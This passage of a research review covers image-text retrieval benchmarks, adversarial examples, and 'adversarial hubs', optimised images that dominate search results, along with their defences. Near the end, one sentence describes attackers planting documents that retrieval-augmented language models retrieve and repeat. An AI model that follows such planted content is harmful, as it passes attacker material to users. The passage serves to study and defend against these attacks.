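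### On SugarCrepe, the order reverses

SugarCrepe's distractors are false captions, so they can be compared with retrieved distractors only when the query is an image. For all six models, SugarCrepe's captions were harder than those that other models had retrieved. On average, the models ranked a correct caption above SugarCrepe's captions 95% of the time and above the retrieved ones 99% of the time. These percentages are high because each photo has five correct captions and only the best one has to rank above the distractor. When only the caption that the false one was made from counted as correct, the models ranked it above SugarCrepe's caption 69% to 80% of the time, 8 to 16 points less than against the retrieved captions.

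Part of the reversal comes from how the retrieved distractors were chosen. As on SVO-Probes, they can outscore the correct captions only if all the correct ones are outside the model's top ten. At least one of the five correct captions per photo was in the top ten for 78% to 95% of the photos, so the retrieved captions had few chances to do so. Adding the model's own mistakes to the comparison brought the crafted and retrieved captions within 5 points of each other, but that combined set has the circular selection problem, so neither comparison is quite fair. The safest reading is that SugarCrepe's captions are about as hard as the wrong captions that a search of COCO returns, and possibly harder.

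The labels are also weaker for SugarCrepe. OpenAI's o3 model judged the COCO lists, and a person checked 709 of its decisions. o3 rejected about a third of the captions that the person accepted as correct. Counting those captions as wrong makes retrieved distractors look harder than they are, so this error can't have produced the reversal.

Beňová and colleagues don't attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to a single cause, but the make-up of the pools may contribute. SVO-Probes contains thousands of short sentences about similar scenes, so an ordinary search of it can turn up near-misses as close as the designers' own. COCO's captions are more varied, and few differ by a single word, whereas SugarCrepe's true and false captions often do.

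### Passing the probe and finding the right item

If crafted distractors were a good stand-in for the ones real searches return, a model that rejected all of a query's crafted distractors should be more likely to return a correct item first when searching with that query. Beňová and colleagues tested this on SVO-Probes, using human judgments because the benchmark's labels leave out most of the correct items.

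The models ranked the correct result above all the crafted distractors for 65% to 86% of the queries. Their first search result was correct for 52% to 91% of those queries, depending on the model and direction, and for 53% to 86% of the rest. The researchers found no statistically significant association, for any model, between outranking the distractors and returning a correct first result.

That is weak evidence of independence, because only 14 to 35 queries per model failed the probe. If 75 queries passed, 25 failed, and about three quarters of the first results were correct, the gap in accuracy between the two groups would have to be nearly 30 points for a test to detect it four times out of five. This study would usually miss a difference of 10 or 15 points, which would matter in practice.

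The probe could still be useful for ranking models even if it predicts nothing about single queries, but with only six models, the evidence is thin. Kendall's tau between probe accuracy and the human-judged accuracy of first results was 0.60 in both directions, which is not statistically significant. The probe also failed to separate FLAVA and SigLIP2, which both scored 86%, although for image queries SigLIP2's first caption was correct 78% of the time and FLAVA's 62%.

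SVO-Probes is better at identifying the kind of mistake models make. All six models had their lowest probe accuracy on verbs, and wrong verbs were also every model's most common error in the retrieved lists, making up 39% to 53% of the incorrect items. Someone who used the probe to decide what to fix first would have correctly chosen verbs.

The judged lists also revealed a fault that the benchmark's balanced pairs had hidden. BLIP-2 has a separate component that decides whether an image and a caption match. It got 63% of the SVO-Probes pairs right, which looks mediocre but usable. But it rejected 77% to 87% of the retrieved candidates that people had accepted. This is the opposite of the bias that Hendricks and Nematzadeh found in older models, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish them.

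### Longer captions and noisier queries

The queries affect how robust a model appears. *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard captions of COCO and Flickr30k with versions that other researchers had made more detailed. The additions are modest, lengthening the average COCO caption from 10.6 to 11.5 words and giving it 38% more adjectives.

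Four dual encoders (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) mostly did better with the detailed captions. Hendriksen and colleagues report average relative gains in Recall@1 of 16.2% for caption queries and 6.4% for image queries, but averages calculated from their printed scores are closer to 13% and 7%. CLIP's Recall@1 for caption queries on COCO is identical to two decimals with both sets of captions, which would be unlikely if the queries had changed. It is believable that detailed captions help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

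They then altered the captions in 13 ways, including shuffled words, typos, synonyms and added statements that are always true and describe nothing in the photo. The table shows the relative loss for ALIGN on caption queries, calculated from the sum of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10.

| Change to the query | Loss with standard COCO captions | Loss with detailed COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 26% | 22% |
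| Typing errors | 11% | 8% |
| Synonyms | 6% | 5% |
| Irrelevant true statement added | 3% | 1% |

Detailed captions reduced all of these losses, presumably because the extra words still help identify the right photo when others are garbled. On Flickr30k, where the original captions are longer, detailed captions reduced the losses for only 5 of the 13 changes. Some changes improved individual results, as when misspelling "couple" as "coupel" moved the right photo up.

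Although none of these changes alters the pool, the results suggest that a drop measured with COCO's short captions may not hold for other ways of describing a photo. A one-word edit also changes a smaller share of a long caption than of a short one. RoCOCO has not been tested with longer captions, so it is unclear whether its drops would be larger or smaller with them.

### Giving each photo its neighbour's caption

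Near-misses can also come from the dataset itself. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) assigned every COCO photo the caption of a different but similar photo. A language model that was not one of the 22 they evaluated decided which captions were similar. The re-pairing changed which pairs counted as correct but not the evaluated models' similarity scores, so the test measures how often a model ranks this particular neighbour's caption or photo first.

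It seldom did. For one version of SigLIP, Recall@1 on image queries fell from 47% with the true captions to 4% with the substitutes. Weng and colleagues express such results as the share of a score's advantage over random pairing that remains:

$$\rho=\frac{M(\text{neighbour})-M(\text{random})}{M(\text{true})-M(\text{random})}$$

Here $M$ is the score under each pairing. Randomly pairing 5,000 items gives a Recall@1 of almost zero, so SigLIP kept about 4/47, or 9%, of its advantage. The 22 models typically kept about a tenth of their advantage in Recall@1 and about half in Recall@10.

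Neighbourhood agreement kept about three quarters of its original value. This measure takes the 50 images most similar to a given image and counts how many of their captions are among the 50 most similar to its own caption. The score stays high because a skiing caption from the wrong skiing photo still has mostly skiing captions around it. Some researchers use such measures instead of a retrieval test to choose between models, and would hardly notice if most of the captions were wrong.

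Two people checked 400 of the substituted captions and agreed that about 61% of them (weighted to represent the whole set) were wrong. So with automatic selection, even when an outside model picks captions from other photos, many of the intended distractors may be acceptable answers. Median Recall@1 fell from 56.0% to 2.5% on the substitutions both people judged wrong, and from 39.4% to 9.2% on the rest.

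With the true captions, the typical model failed to rank the correct item first for 44% of the clearly mismatched sample, but the chosen neighbour ranked first for only 2.5%, so most of the errors involved some other item. The captions that an outside model scores as close are evidently a poor guide to the specific mistake a retrieval model will make, which is the practical argument for collecting distractors from the models' own result lists.

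### When a model's failures decide what is in the test

Using models to find hard items can distort comparisons between models, a problem researchers have studied most closely in tests of language understanding. Adversarial filtering starts from an ordinary test set and keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong or can't easily get right. In a hypothetical case, two models each fail 20 of 100 questions, and 10 of those failures are shared. The models are equally accurate on the full set, but if the designers keep only the 20 questions that the first model failed, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

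Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four test sets. They used each model in turn to filter the test sets. They trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal vectors, removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few easy items remained. Then they evaluated all 18 models on the items that were left.

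Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, with chance at about 33%. But the models' ranking depended on the filter. A model nearly always fell several places, and never rose, when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. The filters also kept a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison relied increasingly on questions without a clear answer.

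Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach of filtering benchmarks to guarantee that current models fail. Filtering can remove tests of skills that the filter model already has, even if those skills are essential to the task. It can also reward a new model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. They add that one could build an unreasonable benchmark for any imperfect model by collecting all its errors. The retrieved distractors in the SVO-Probes study come close to this when a model is tested on the ones it retrieved itself, which is why Beňová and colleagues don't treat that condition as a test.

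Hard items are still useful. Bowman and Dahl accept that experts' hand-made test sets help diagnose specific failures, but object to using them to rank models or set priorities for a whole field. They also want benchmarks to be harder or larger, because detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as the few thousand needed to detect one from 80% to 81%. Most candidates in COCO's image pool are easy to reject, so most of the comparisons add little information. Even an unrepresentative item can help isolate a cause. If a model prefers a false caption that differs from the true one only in its verb, the verb is probably the source of the error. The cause is harder to identify when a model returns the wrong photo out of 5,000, because that photo may differ from the right one in a dozen ways.

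This defence holds for claims about which weaknesses exist, but not for claims about how often they occur, because the designers chose how often the test would provoke them.

### What this implies for RoCOCO

The comparison between crafted and retrieved distractors covered SugarCrepe and SVO-Probes, which gave opposite results, but not RoCOCO. RoCOCO's altered captions are more like SugarCrepe's than SVO-Probes', since both sets are COCO captions with small edits. But Park and colleagues did not filter RoCOCO's captions for fluency or report checking them against the photos, so the SugarCrepe result may not hold for RoCOCO.

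The published scores allow a partial comparison. On the clean test, BLIP ViT-L ranked an ordinary COCO caption counted as wrong first for 17.6% of photos. With the random-word captions added, it ranked an altered caption first for 24.0%. The two sets are the same size, so RoCOCO's distractors are harder for this model than the retrieved ones, as SugarCrepe's seem to be. The same figures for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 are 49.9% and 33.6%, but they don't show which set is harder, because most of the altered captions that CLIP ranked first replaced one that was already wrong.

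BLIP ViT-L's drop on these captions consists only of new errors, so it doesn't measure how often searches fail in a collection where such captions are rare.

Phang and colleagues' results also bear on the four models that voted on which word to replace. RoCOCO's method is milder than adversarial filtering because the vote only picks a word within each caption and doesn't remove captions for being too easy. Using four models may also help, since Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different filters might reduce the penalty on any one of them. Their advice against judging a test's difficulty by the models that helped build it still applies, and RoCOCO's most quoted result is for BLIP, one of the four. The drops for ALBEF, SAF and SGR, whose families had no part in the vote, are a better guide to RoCOCO's difficulty.

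Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could collect the top ten captions that several models return for a sample of RoCOCO's photos, have people mark the wrong ones, and compare how often the correct caption beats those with how often it beats its own altered version. Beňová and colleagues paid about $6 for o3 to judge more than 6,500 pairs from the COCO lists in their own study. Human checks would account for most of the expense.

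## How these tests relate to adversarial examples and to attacks on search pools

When Park and colleagues first posted RoCOCO in 2023, they called its altered captions and images "adversarial". In machine learning, that word usually refers to the opposite failure, in which changes to a photo that are too small for people to see make a classifier name the wrong object. RoCOCO's changes are obvious to a person but often barely affect the model's score. A model can resist one failure and not the other, and some defences against tiny changes make models more likely to miss obvious ones.

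### Small changes that alter the output

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They started from images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a change $r$ and a wrong label $l$, the problem is

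$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they approximated it. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of photos, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered version an ostrich.

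Later work often fixes a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change instead of looking for the smallest one. If $O(x)$ is the label that a person would give, an adversarial example $x^*$ of a correctly classified image $x$ satisfies

$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad O(x^*)=O(x)$$

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

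Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes can have a large effect because networks behave much like linear models, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. An image has so many values that small changes can add up to a large one if they all push the total in the same direction. They changed each pixel value in an ImageNet photo by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, and this changed the network's label.

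For example, a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and every value changes by 0.007. If all the changes push the weighted total the same way, it moves by about 10.5. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.03. The two altered photos differ equally from the original, but the first changes the output nearly 400 times as much.

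A model's resistance to random damage is weak evidence that it will resist a deliberate search for inputs that fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. The network got none right when the changes were much smaller but designed to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also gave little protection against adversarial examples. One digit classifier misread 89% of such examples. Training on them cut the error rate to 18%, but training on random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%.

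### Changes in meaning that leave the output alone

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the reverse error. A classifier is invariant to a change if its output stays the same, which is desirable when the lighting changes but not when the object does. The invariance is excessive if the correct label changes and the output doesn't:

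$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x)$$

Researchers produced images that looked like quite different objects, yet a classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard classifier. The researchers found the same failure in ResNet-152, a more conventional network.

The simplest experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues shows that ordinary accuracy can miss this error completely. A network had to identify which of two spheres, one ten times as wide as the other, a point lay on. It got 100% right, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along certain directions without changing the network's answer.

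RoCOCO's caption test looks for a similar failure in retrieval. Let $x$ be the photo of a woman with an umbrella, $c$ its original caption and $\tilde c$ the version with "gun". The model makes the error that RoCOCO is designed to provoke if

$$s(x,\tilde c)>s(x,c)$$

where $s$ is the similarity between photo and caption. If the new word hardly moves the similarity, a tiny difference decides which caption ranks higher. Park and colleagues increased the chance of this by replacing the nouns with the least influence on the caption's vector.

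The parallel isn't exact, because excessive invariance means that the output stays the same, whereas RoCOCO counts an error only if a false caption scores higher than all the correct ones. A false caption could also win because the new word greatly raised the similarity score, in which case the model did respond to the change, but in the wrong direction. Park and colleagues report which caption ranked first but not by how much, so their results don't separate the two cases.

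Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective for classifiers, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence. Something similar may happen in a dual encoder. Suppose a caption mentions a tram and an umbrella, and no other caption in the training batch mentions a tram. The word "tram" is then enough to match the caption with its photo, so training does little to make the model check for the umbrella. Neither paper tested this explanation on dual encoders, but it is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that adding corrupted captions to the training helped.

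RoCOCO's blended and patched images penalise the kind of stability that defences against adversarial examples are meant to produce. By the classical standard, a robust model should give a photo and a faint blend of it the same score because the scene is still the same, but that model would lose half its Recall@1 on RoCOCO.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed why this can happen.

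The problem comes from using a simple distance, such as the total change in pixel values, to decide which changes a model should ignore. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple changes the pixel values by the same total amount as spreading imperceptible noise over the whole photo. A model should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but a rule based only on the amount of change can't distinguish them. If the limit is low, harmless changes above it may still fool the model, while a high limit also trains the model to ignore the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this problem would be as hard as solving the classification task.

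They tested the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong resistance to small changes. An automated method altered 100 digits to try to make each look like a different number, and 40 people read the altered digits along with other images. For 55 of the digits, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new number. The successful alterations changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in an image.

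An undefended network agreed with the readers on 80% of the digits that now looked like another number. The five defended networks agreed on only 27% to 58%, although all six scored 99% on the unaltered digits. The networks most resistant to this type of pixel change did worst. Training against even small changes made networks more likely to miss that a digit had become a different one.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence that mathematically guaranteed the network would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits, however an attacker changed them within a set limit. They altered 100 digits within that limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with human readers on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand, it agreed with human readers on 12%. The guarantee was valid, but it covered some changes that made the original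 label wrong.

Captions have a similar problem if we measure distance by the number of changed words. A model that ignores all one-word changes will accept "gun" in place of "umbrella", and a model that reacts to all of them will reject harmless rewordings. Kamath and colleagues reported the second error in 2024.

The trade-off applies to a classifier's final label under a poorly chosen distance, so a dual encoder doesn't have to get worse at one task as it improves at the other. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work in which robust training had the opposite effect on a network's internal values, making it harder to find two images with different meanings but nearly identical values. Since dual encoders compare vectors rather than assign labels, robust training might help them with both errors, though the digit experiments can't establish whether it does.

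### What changes, who sees it and who chooses it

The hard test sets and attacks differ in four ways that affect what a low score means: whether they change the query or the pool, whether a person would notice the change, how the designers found the input, and what the designers knew about the model. The table also includes ImageNet-A (a set of unaltered photos) and adversarial hubs (images an attacker has optimised to rank highly for many searches).

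| Test | What changes | Would a person notice? | How the input is chosen | Knowledge of the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical adversarial example | The image to classify | Usually not | By a search for a change that fools the model | Often complete |
| ImageNet-A | Nothing | There is no alteration | By keeping photos that two fixed models got wrong | None, for models not used in the filter |
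| RoCOCO captions | The pool of captions | Yes | In advance, by a vote and a random replacement | Text vectors of four of the 14 models |
| RoCOCO images | The pool of images | Usually | At random | None |
| Adversarial hub | One image in the pool | The pixel changes are slight, but the result is irrelevant | By optimising it to rank highly | From complete to very little |

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from real photos on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran the photos through two versions of ResNet-50, a common classifier, and discarded any that either version got right or nearly right. From the rest, they chose clear photos that belonged to only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 were included in the final set of 7,500 images.

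DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filter, classified only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. On ordinary photos from the same 200 classes, classifiers usually scored at least 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photos for being too easy, so the low score is not an estimate of how often classifiers fail.

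ImageNet-A contains examples of both kinds of error. A classifier gave very different labels to successive frames of a swimming alligator, so it was too sensitive to small differences. Classifiers also associated wood with nails, which suggests that they weren't sensitive enough to whether a nail was present. Adversarial training, the standard defence against small pixel changes, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, so success against artificial changes evidently didn't carry over to difficult real photos.

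Of the tests described earlier, the retrieved distractors that Beňová and colleagues collected are closest to ImageNet-A, because both consist of real items that models got wrong. RoCOCO's captions are closer to a classical attack in one respect, because the vote used models' vectors to find weak spots. But Park and colleagues did not search for the replacement word that would lower each model's score the most, so RoCOCO's drops are not worst-case results even for one-word changes.

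### From malicious uploads to robustness

In the 2023 version of RoCOCO, Park and colleagues warned that because anyone can upload content to online platforms, a malicious user could insert pornography or hateful images into legitimate photos. A search might then rank the altered photo above the original. They gave a similar warning about text with a changed detail, and titled one figure "Attack Scenario".

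In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues no longer mention a malicious uploader. Their "adversarial captions" became "semantically altered captions", and the "fake" photo in each blend became an "unrelated" one. In the introduction, they now give image generation and robotics as reasons to test robustness. They also explain that attacks usually preserve meaning and escape notice, while their own changes are visible and disrupt the meaning. The image results are identical in the two versions, so they are reinterpreting the same scores.

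In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that papers on defending against small changes to inputs had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to a specific security concern. They say researchers who make a security claim should describe a plausible attacker, including the attacker's goals, knowledge of the system, available inputs and whether they act before or after the defender.

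One of their examples is a pirate who streams a boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and has no reason to keep the changes imperceptible, because viewers will put up with obvious ones as long as they can watch the match. A spammer who uploads pictures to a search service has similar freedom, because the advertisement has to be legible but doesn't have to look identical to an earlier picture.

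By this standard, the 2023 scenario is plausible but incomplete. The attacker's aim is clear, and uploading an edited photo requires no knowledge of the model. But a real attacker would choose what to insert and where, whereas RoCOCO picks both at random. Few attackers could add an altered copy of every photo on a large platform. The test also counts only the top result, although an offensive picture ranked second would still reach the person searching.

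The order of moves matters too. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first, because a fixed method of attack produces a fixed kind of input, which the defender can collect and train on. Park and colleagues gave BLIP a similar advantage by retraining it on captions that used the test's own vocabulary.

The 2024 framing suits the method better, but "robustness" is still ambiguous. A model that is robust to classical adversarial examples keeps its output when a small change doesn't affect the meaning, whereas a model that is robust on RoCOCO's captions has to change its score when the meaning changes.

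### One image at the top of 21,000 searches

Other researchers later studied the malicious uploader too. Dual encoders already have natural hubs, which are images that rank first for many captions they don't match. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could turn an image of their choice into a much stronger hub. The image could be an advertisement that appears in searches for food, cars and houses, for example.

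They added one optimised image, called a hub, to the standard COCO pool, then searched the pool using all 25,000 captions as queries. No pixel value in the hub differed from the starting photo by more than 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. They repeated the test with 100 different hubs and averaged the results. Two of the models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, also handle sound. All values in the table are percentages of queries.

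| Model | Correct photo first, clean pool | Correct photo first, hub added | Hub first | Correct photo in top ten, clean → hub added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 | 81.0 → 79.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 | 81.1 → 79.9 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 | 64.1 → 62.2 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 50.7 → 49.3 |

With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102.

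Recall@10 barely changes under the attack, because one added image can push the correct photo down by only one place, which removes it from the top ten only if it was tenth. A search service that monitored only Recall@10 would see a drop of about one point for ImageBind, even though most searches returned the same irrelevant image first. The vulnerability doesn't show in clean scores either. ImageBind and AudioCLIP differ by 30 points in clean Recall@1, but in each model a single image came first for most queries.

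The pixel changes in RoCOCO's blended images can be about as small as those in an optimised hub. At a weight of 0.9, a blended value stays within the hub's limit of 16 steps wherever the two photos differ by 160 steps or less. For CLIP ViT-B/16, which had the largest drop on this set, 5,000 blended images together ranked first for about 9,750 captions, or about two per image. ImageBind's optimised hub ranked first for more than 21,000. The models differ, but most of this gap must come from choosing the hub's pixel changes deliberately.

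Images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space, which helps explain why one image can outrank so many others. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photo and its correct caption is only 0.311, while a hub averaged 0.392 with captions in general. The correct photo is typically so far from its caption that another image can outrank it without matching the caption's content.

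Searches that use a photo as the query were harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested these on 200 bird photos, one per species, with 5,724 other photos as queries. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries and in the top ten for 88%. They suggest that photos are already close to one another in the shared space, which makes it harder for a hub to be the closest.

An attacker may want a hub to appear only in searches on one subject. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for groups of related captions. These ranked first for every caption in their group, but also for 8.6% of unrelated captions. In a test with 25,000 captions, that is more than 2,000 unrelated searches, about 20 times as many as for the strongest natural hub, which makes these hubs fairly conspicuous. Hubs that targeted captions containing a particular word ranked first for 29% of those captions and 0.2% of the others.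 That 0.2% is about 50 captions, few enough that such a hub could be mistaken for a natural one.

### Attackers who know less about the system

The main results assume that the attacker has the model and 100 typical queries. The first assumption is realistic for services that use public models such as CLIP. When Zhang and colleagues used other models to make the hub, it still ranked first for about 77% of queries in ImageBind and 76% in OpenCLIP ViT. These two models have closely related image networks, so an attacker who had one could often attack the other. Against AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP ResNet-50, the hubs ranked first for only 0.1% to 0.2% of queries. Szegedy and colleagues also found uneven transfer in 2013, when adversarial images of digits made for one network fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time.

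An attacker who had no similar model but could submit up to 100,000 inputs to the target did much worse than one with full access. This attacker's hubs ranked first for less than 1% of queries in ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT and for about 5% in the other two models. Less suitable sample queries also weakened the attack. The hub ranked first for 36% of COCO queries when the sample queries were captions from a video dataset, and for 5% when they were descriptions from the bird dataset.

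Zhang and colleagues also tested an example application from Pinecone, which sells vector databases. The application finds images from a query photo, and they filled it with the 200 bird photos. They didn't have the exact model behind the application, so they made their hubs with a public version of CLIP.

| Pinecone's example application | In first place | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct photo, clean pool | 25.4% | 52.7% |
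| Correct photo, hub added | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| Hub | 7.5% | 31.7% |

An image ranked at random among 201 would come first for 0.5% of queries and in the top five for 2.5%. The hub therefore appeared far more often than it would by chance, but it displaced few correct results. This result shows that the attack can work on software outside a research benchmark without access to the exact model. It may not hold for a customer's live service with millions of images, where many more photos would compete with the hub and the company might check uploads.

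These encoders all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to attack. The 2026 copy of the paper reports the same models, so it doesn't show whether encoders released in 2025 or 2026 have improved.

### Defences that work until the attacker narrows the target

The most successful defence was a method other researchers had developed for natural hubs. It compares each image with a bank of typical queries and reduces the scores of images that rank highly for too many of them. With this defence, the general-purpose hub in ImageBind went from ranking first for 85% of queries to ranking first for none. The correct photo ranked first for 49.7% of queries, slightly more than the 48.4% in the clean pool without the defence, because the method also suppresses natural hubs.

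The defence did much less against hubs with a narrow subject. Hubs aimed at a group of related captions still ranked first for 95% of those captions, and hubs aimed at a single word fell only from 29% to 23%. An image that ranks highly for a few related queries can look much like a relevant result. Zhang and colleagues didn't design any of these hubs to avoid the defence, so hubs designed to avoid it might do better.

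The defence is also demanding for a large service, which would need a representative bank of queries and would have to repeat the calculations whenever someone added an image. Updating only occasionally would leave new hubs unchecked in between. With a faster version of the defence, the general-purpose hub came first for only 3% of queries but stayed in the top ten for 45%.

Blurring, compressing or otherwise processing the images as a defense reduced ordinary Recall@1 by 14.1% on average. The defense could still fail against an attacker who expected it, since hubs designed to withstand the processing ranked first for about a quarter of ImageBind's queries. Zhang and colleagues doubt that adversarial training will scale to large retrieval models. They add that retrieval also has a trade-off between the two kinds of error, because a model must respond to small differences to tell similar photos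 apart, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity.

Researchers have attacked text collections in a related way. Some language models search a set of documents before they answer, and an attacker who can add a document may try to get the model to retrieve it and repeat its contents. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks are easier to hide in images, because small pixel changes are harder to spot than the odd phrasing in many attack documents. They leave to future work attacks on assistants that search images before answering.

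### What a good RoCOCO score would imply

A good score on RoCOCO's captions wouldn't imply resistance to small pixel changes or to hubs. Both attacks change an image, but the caption sets contain only ordinary photos, so a model can do well on them because its text network gives "gun" and "umbrella" clearly different vectors. A model could also have an image network that is completely stable under small changes and still fail on these captions because its text network gives the two words similar vectors.

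The blended and patched images seem closer to these attacks, but a good score on them wouldn't be reassuring either. The changes to these images are random, and the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise gained almost no resistance to deliberate changes. To do well on the faintest blends, a model must also tell them apart from the originals, so a model that is more stable under small changes might score worse.

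These arguments rest on how the tests work, because the published scores don't allow a direct check. Park and colleagues tested different versions of the CLIP family of models than Zhang and colleagues did. Tramèr and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same networks and found that the ones that best resisted small changes were worse at detecting a change in meaning. However, those networks classified handwritten digits and did not perform searches.

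Search service operators also need different checks for the two problems. Counting how often each image ranks first would reveal a general-purpose hub, because it appears hundreds of times more often than any natural hub. The same count would miss a caption with one false word, which may rank first for a single photo and look like any other result until someone compares the caption with the photo.

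## Misleading-input tests of current image-reading assistants

The models in RoCOCO's results date from 2022 or earlier and return similarity scores, but most people now use vision-language models as assistants. Assistants have no pool of captions to which researchers can add false ones, so researchers mislead them in other ways, such as altering a familiar object or removing the picture and leaving the question. A steep fall in accuracy suggests a weakness when researchers add false captions to a pool, but accuracy should fall when they remove the picture from a question that depends on it, so a score that stays high is the worrying result in that test.

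### Two photos, two questions, four answers

*NaturalBench* (2024) is a set of questions about ordinary photos, arranged so that a model can't do well without using the photos. Each test group has two similar photos and two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the photos. An invented group might look like this:

| Question | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the umbrella open? | Yes | No |
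| Is the woman facing the tram? | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the photos will give the same answer to a question for both, so it gets half of the individual answers right but never gets every answer in a group right.

The benchmark's designers searched Flickr30k for pairs of similar photos whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2 had matched wrongly, for example by scoring a photo as more similar to the other photo's caption than to its own. They kept about 2,000 pairs. Annotators then discarded about 800 because one of the captions described both photos, so about two in five of the apparent mistakes were correct matches that the dataset had not labelled, a problem that also distorts COCO scores. ChatGPT wrote questions meant to distinguish the photos in each remaining pair, and a question was kept only if two annotators agreed on its answer. With further photos from DOCCI, the English part of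 the benchmark has 7,600 photo-question pairs in 1,900 groups of four.

The strictest measure is the group score, which requires all four answers to be right. Random guessing passes one group in 16. The table gives percentages for some of the 55 models tested, with their years of release.

| Model | Single answers | Both photos right for a question | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
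| GPT-4 Vision (2023) | 75.0 | 52.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The best model, o3, trails people by 11 points on single answers and by 37 on whole groups. Most of that increase comes from requiring all four answers in a group to be correct. A model that got each answer right 86.1% of the time, independently, would pass 0.861⁴, or 55%, of the groups, which is almost exactly what o3 scored. So the group score adds little information beyond o3's single-answer accuracy.

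It adds more for older models. The same calculation for LLaVA-1.5 gives 23%, but the model passed only 15% of groups because it often repeated an answer for both photos. On pairs of photos, LLaVA-1.5 scored 8 points below what independent errors would produce, GPT-4o about 2 points below and o3 less than 1. The habit of repeating answers has clearly shrunk, but it may not have disappeared. Because questions vary in difficulty, real scores should be higher than the calculated ones, as they are for people, so even a small shortfall may reflect some repeated answers.

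The designers also measured this answer bias by taking the probability a model gave to each answer and adjusting the threshold between the answers, separately for each group, until the model gave each one twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. Like the matching score of Zhu and colleagues, this method requires knowing how the group was put together, and it raises the chance level, here from 6.3% to 16.7%.

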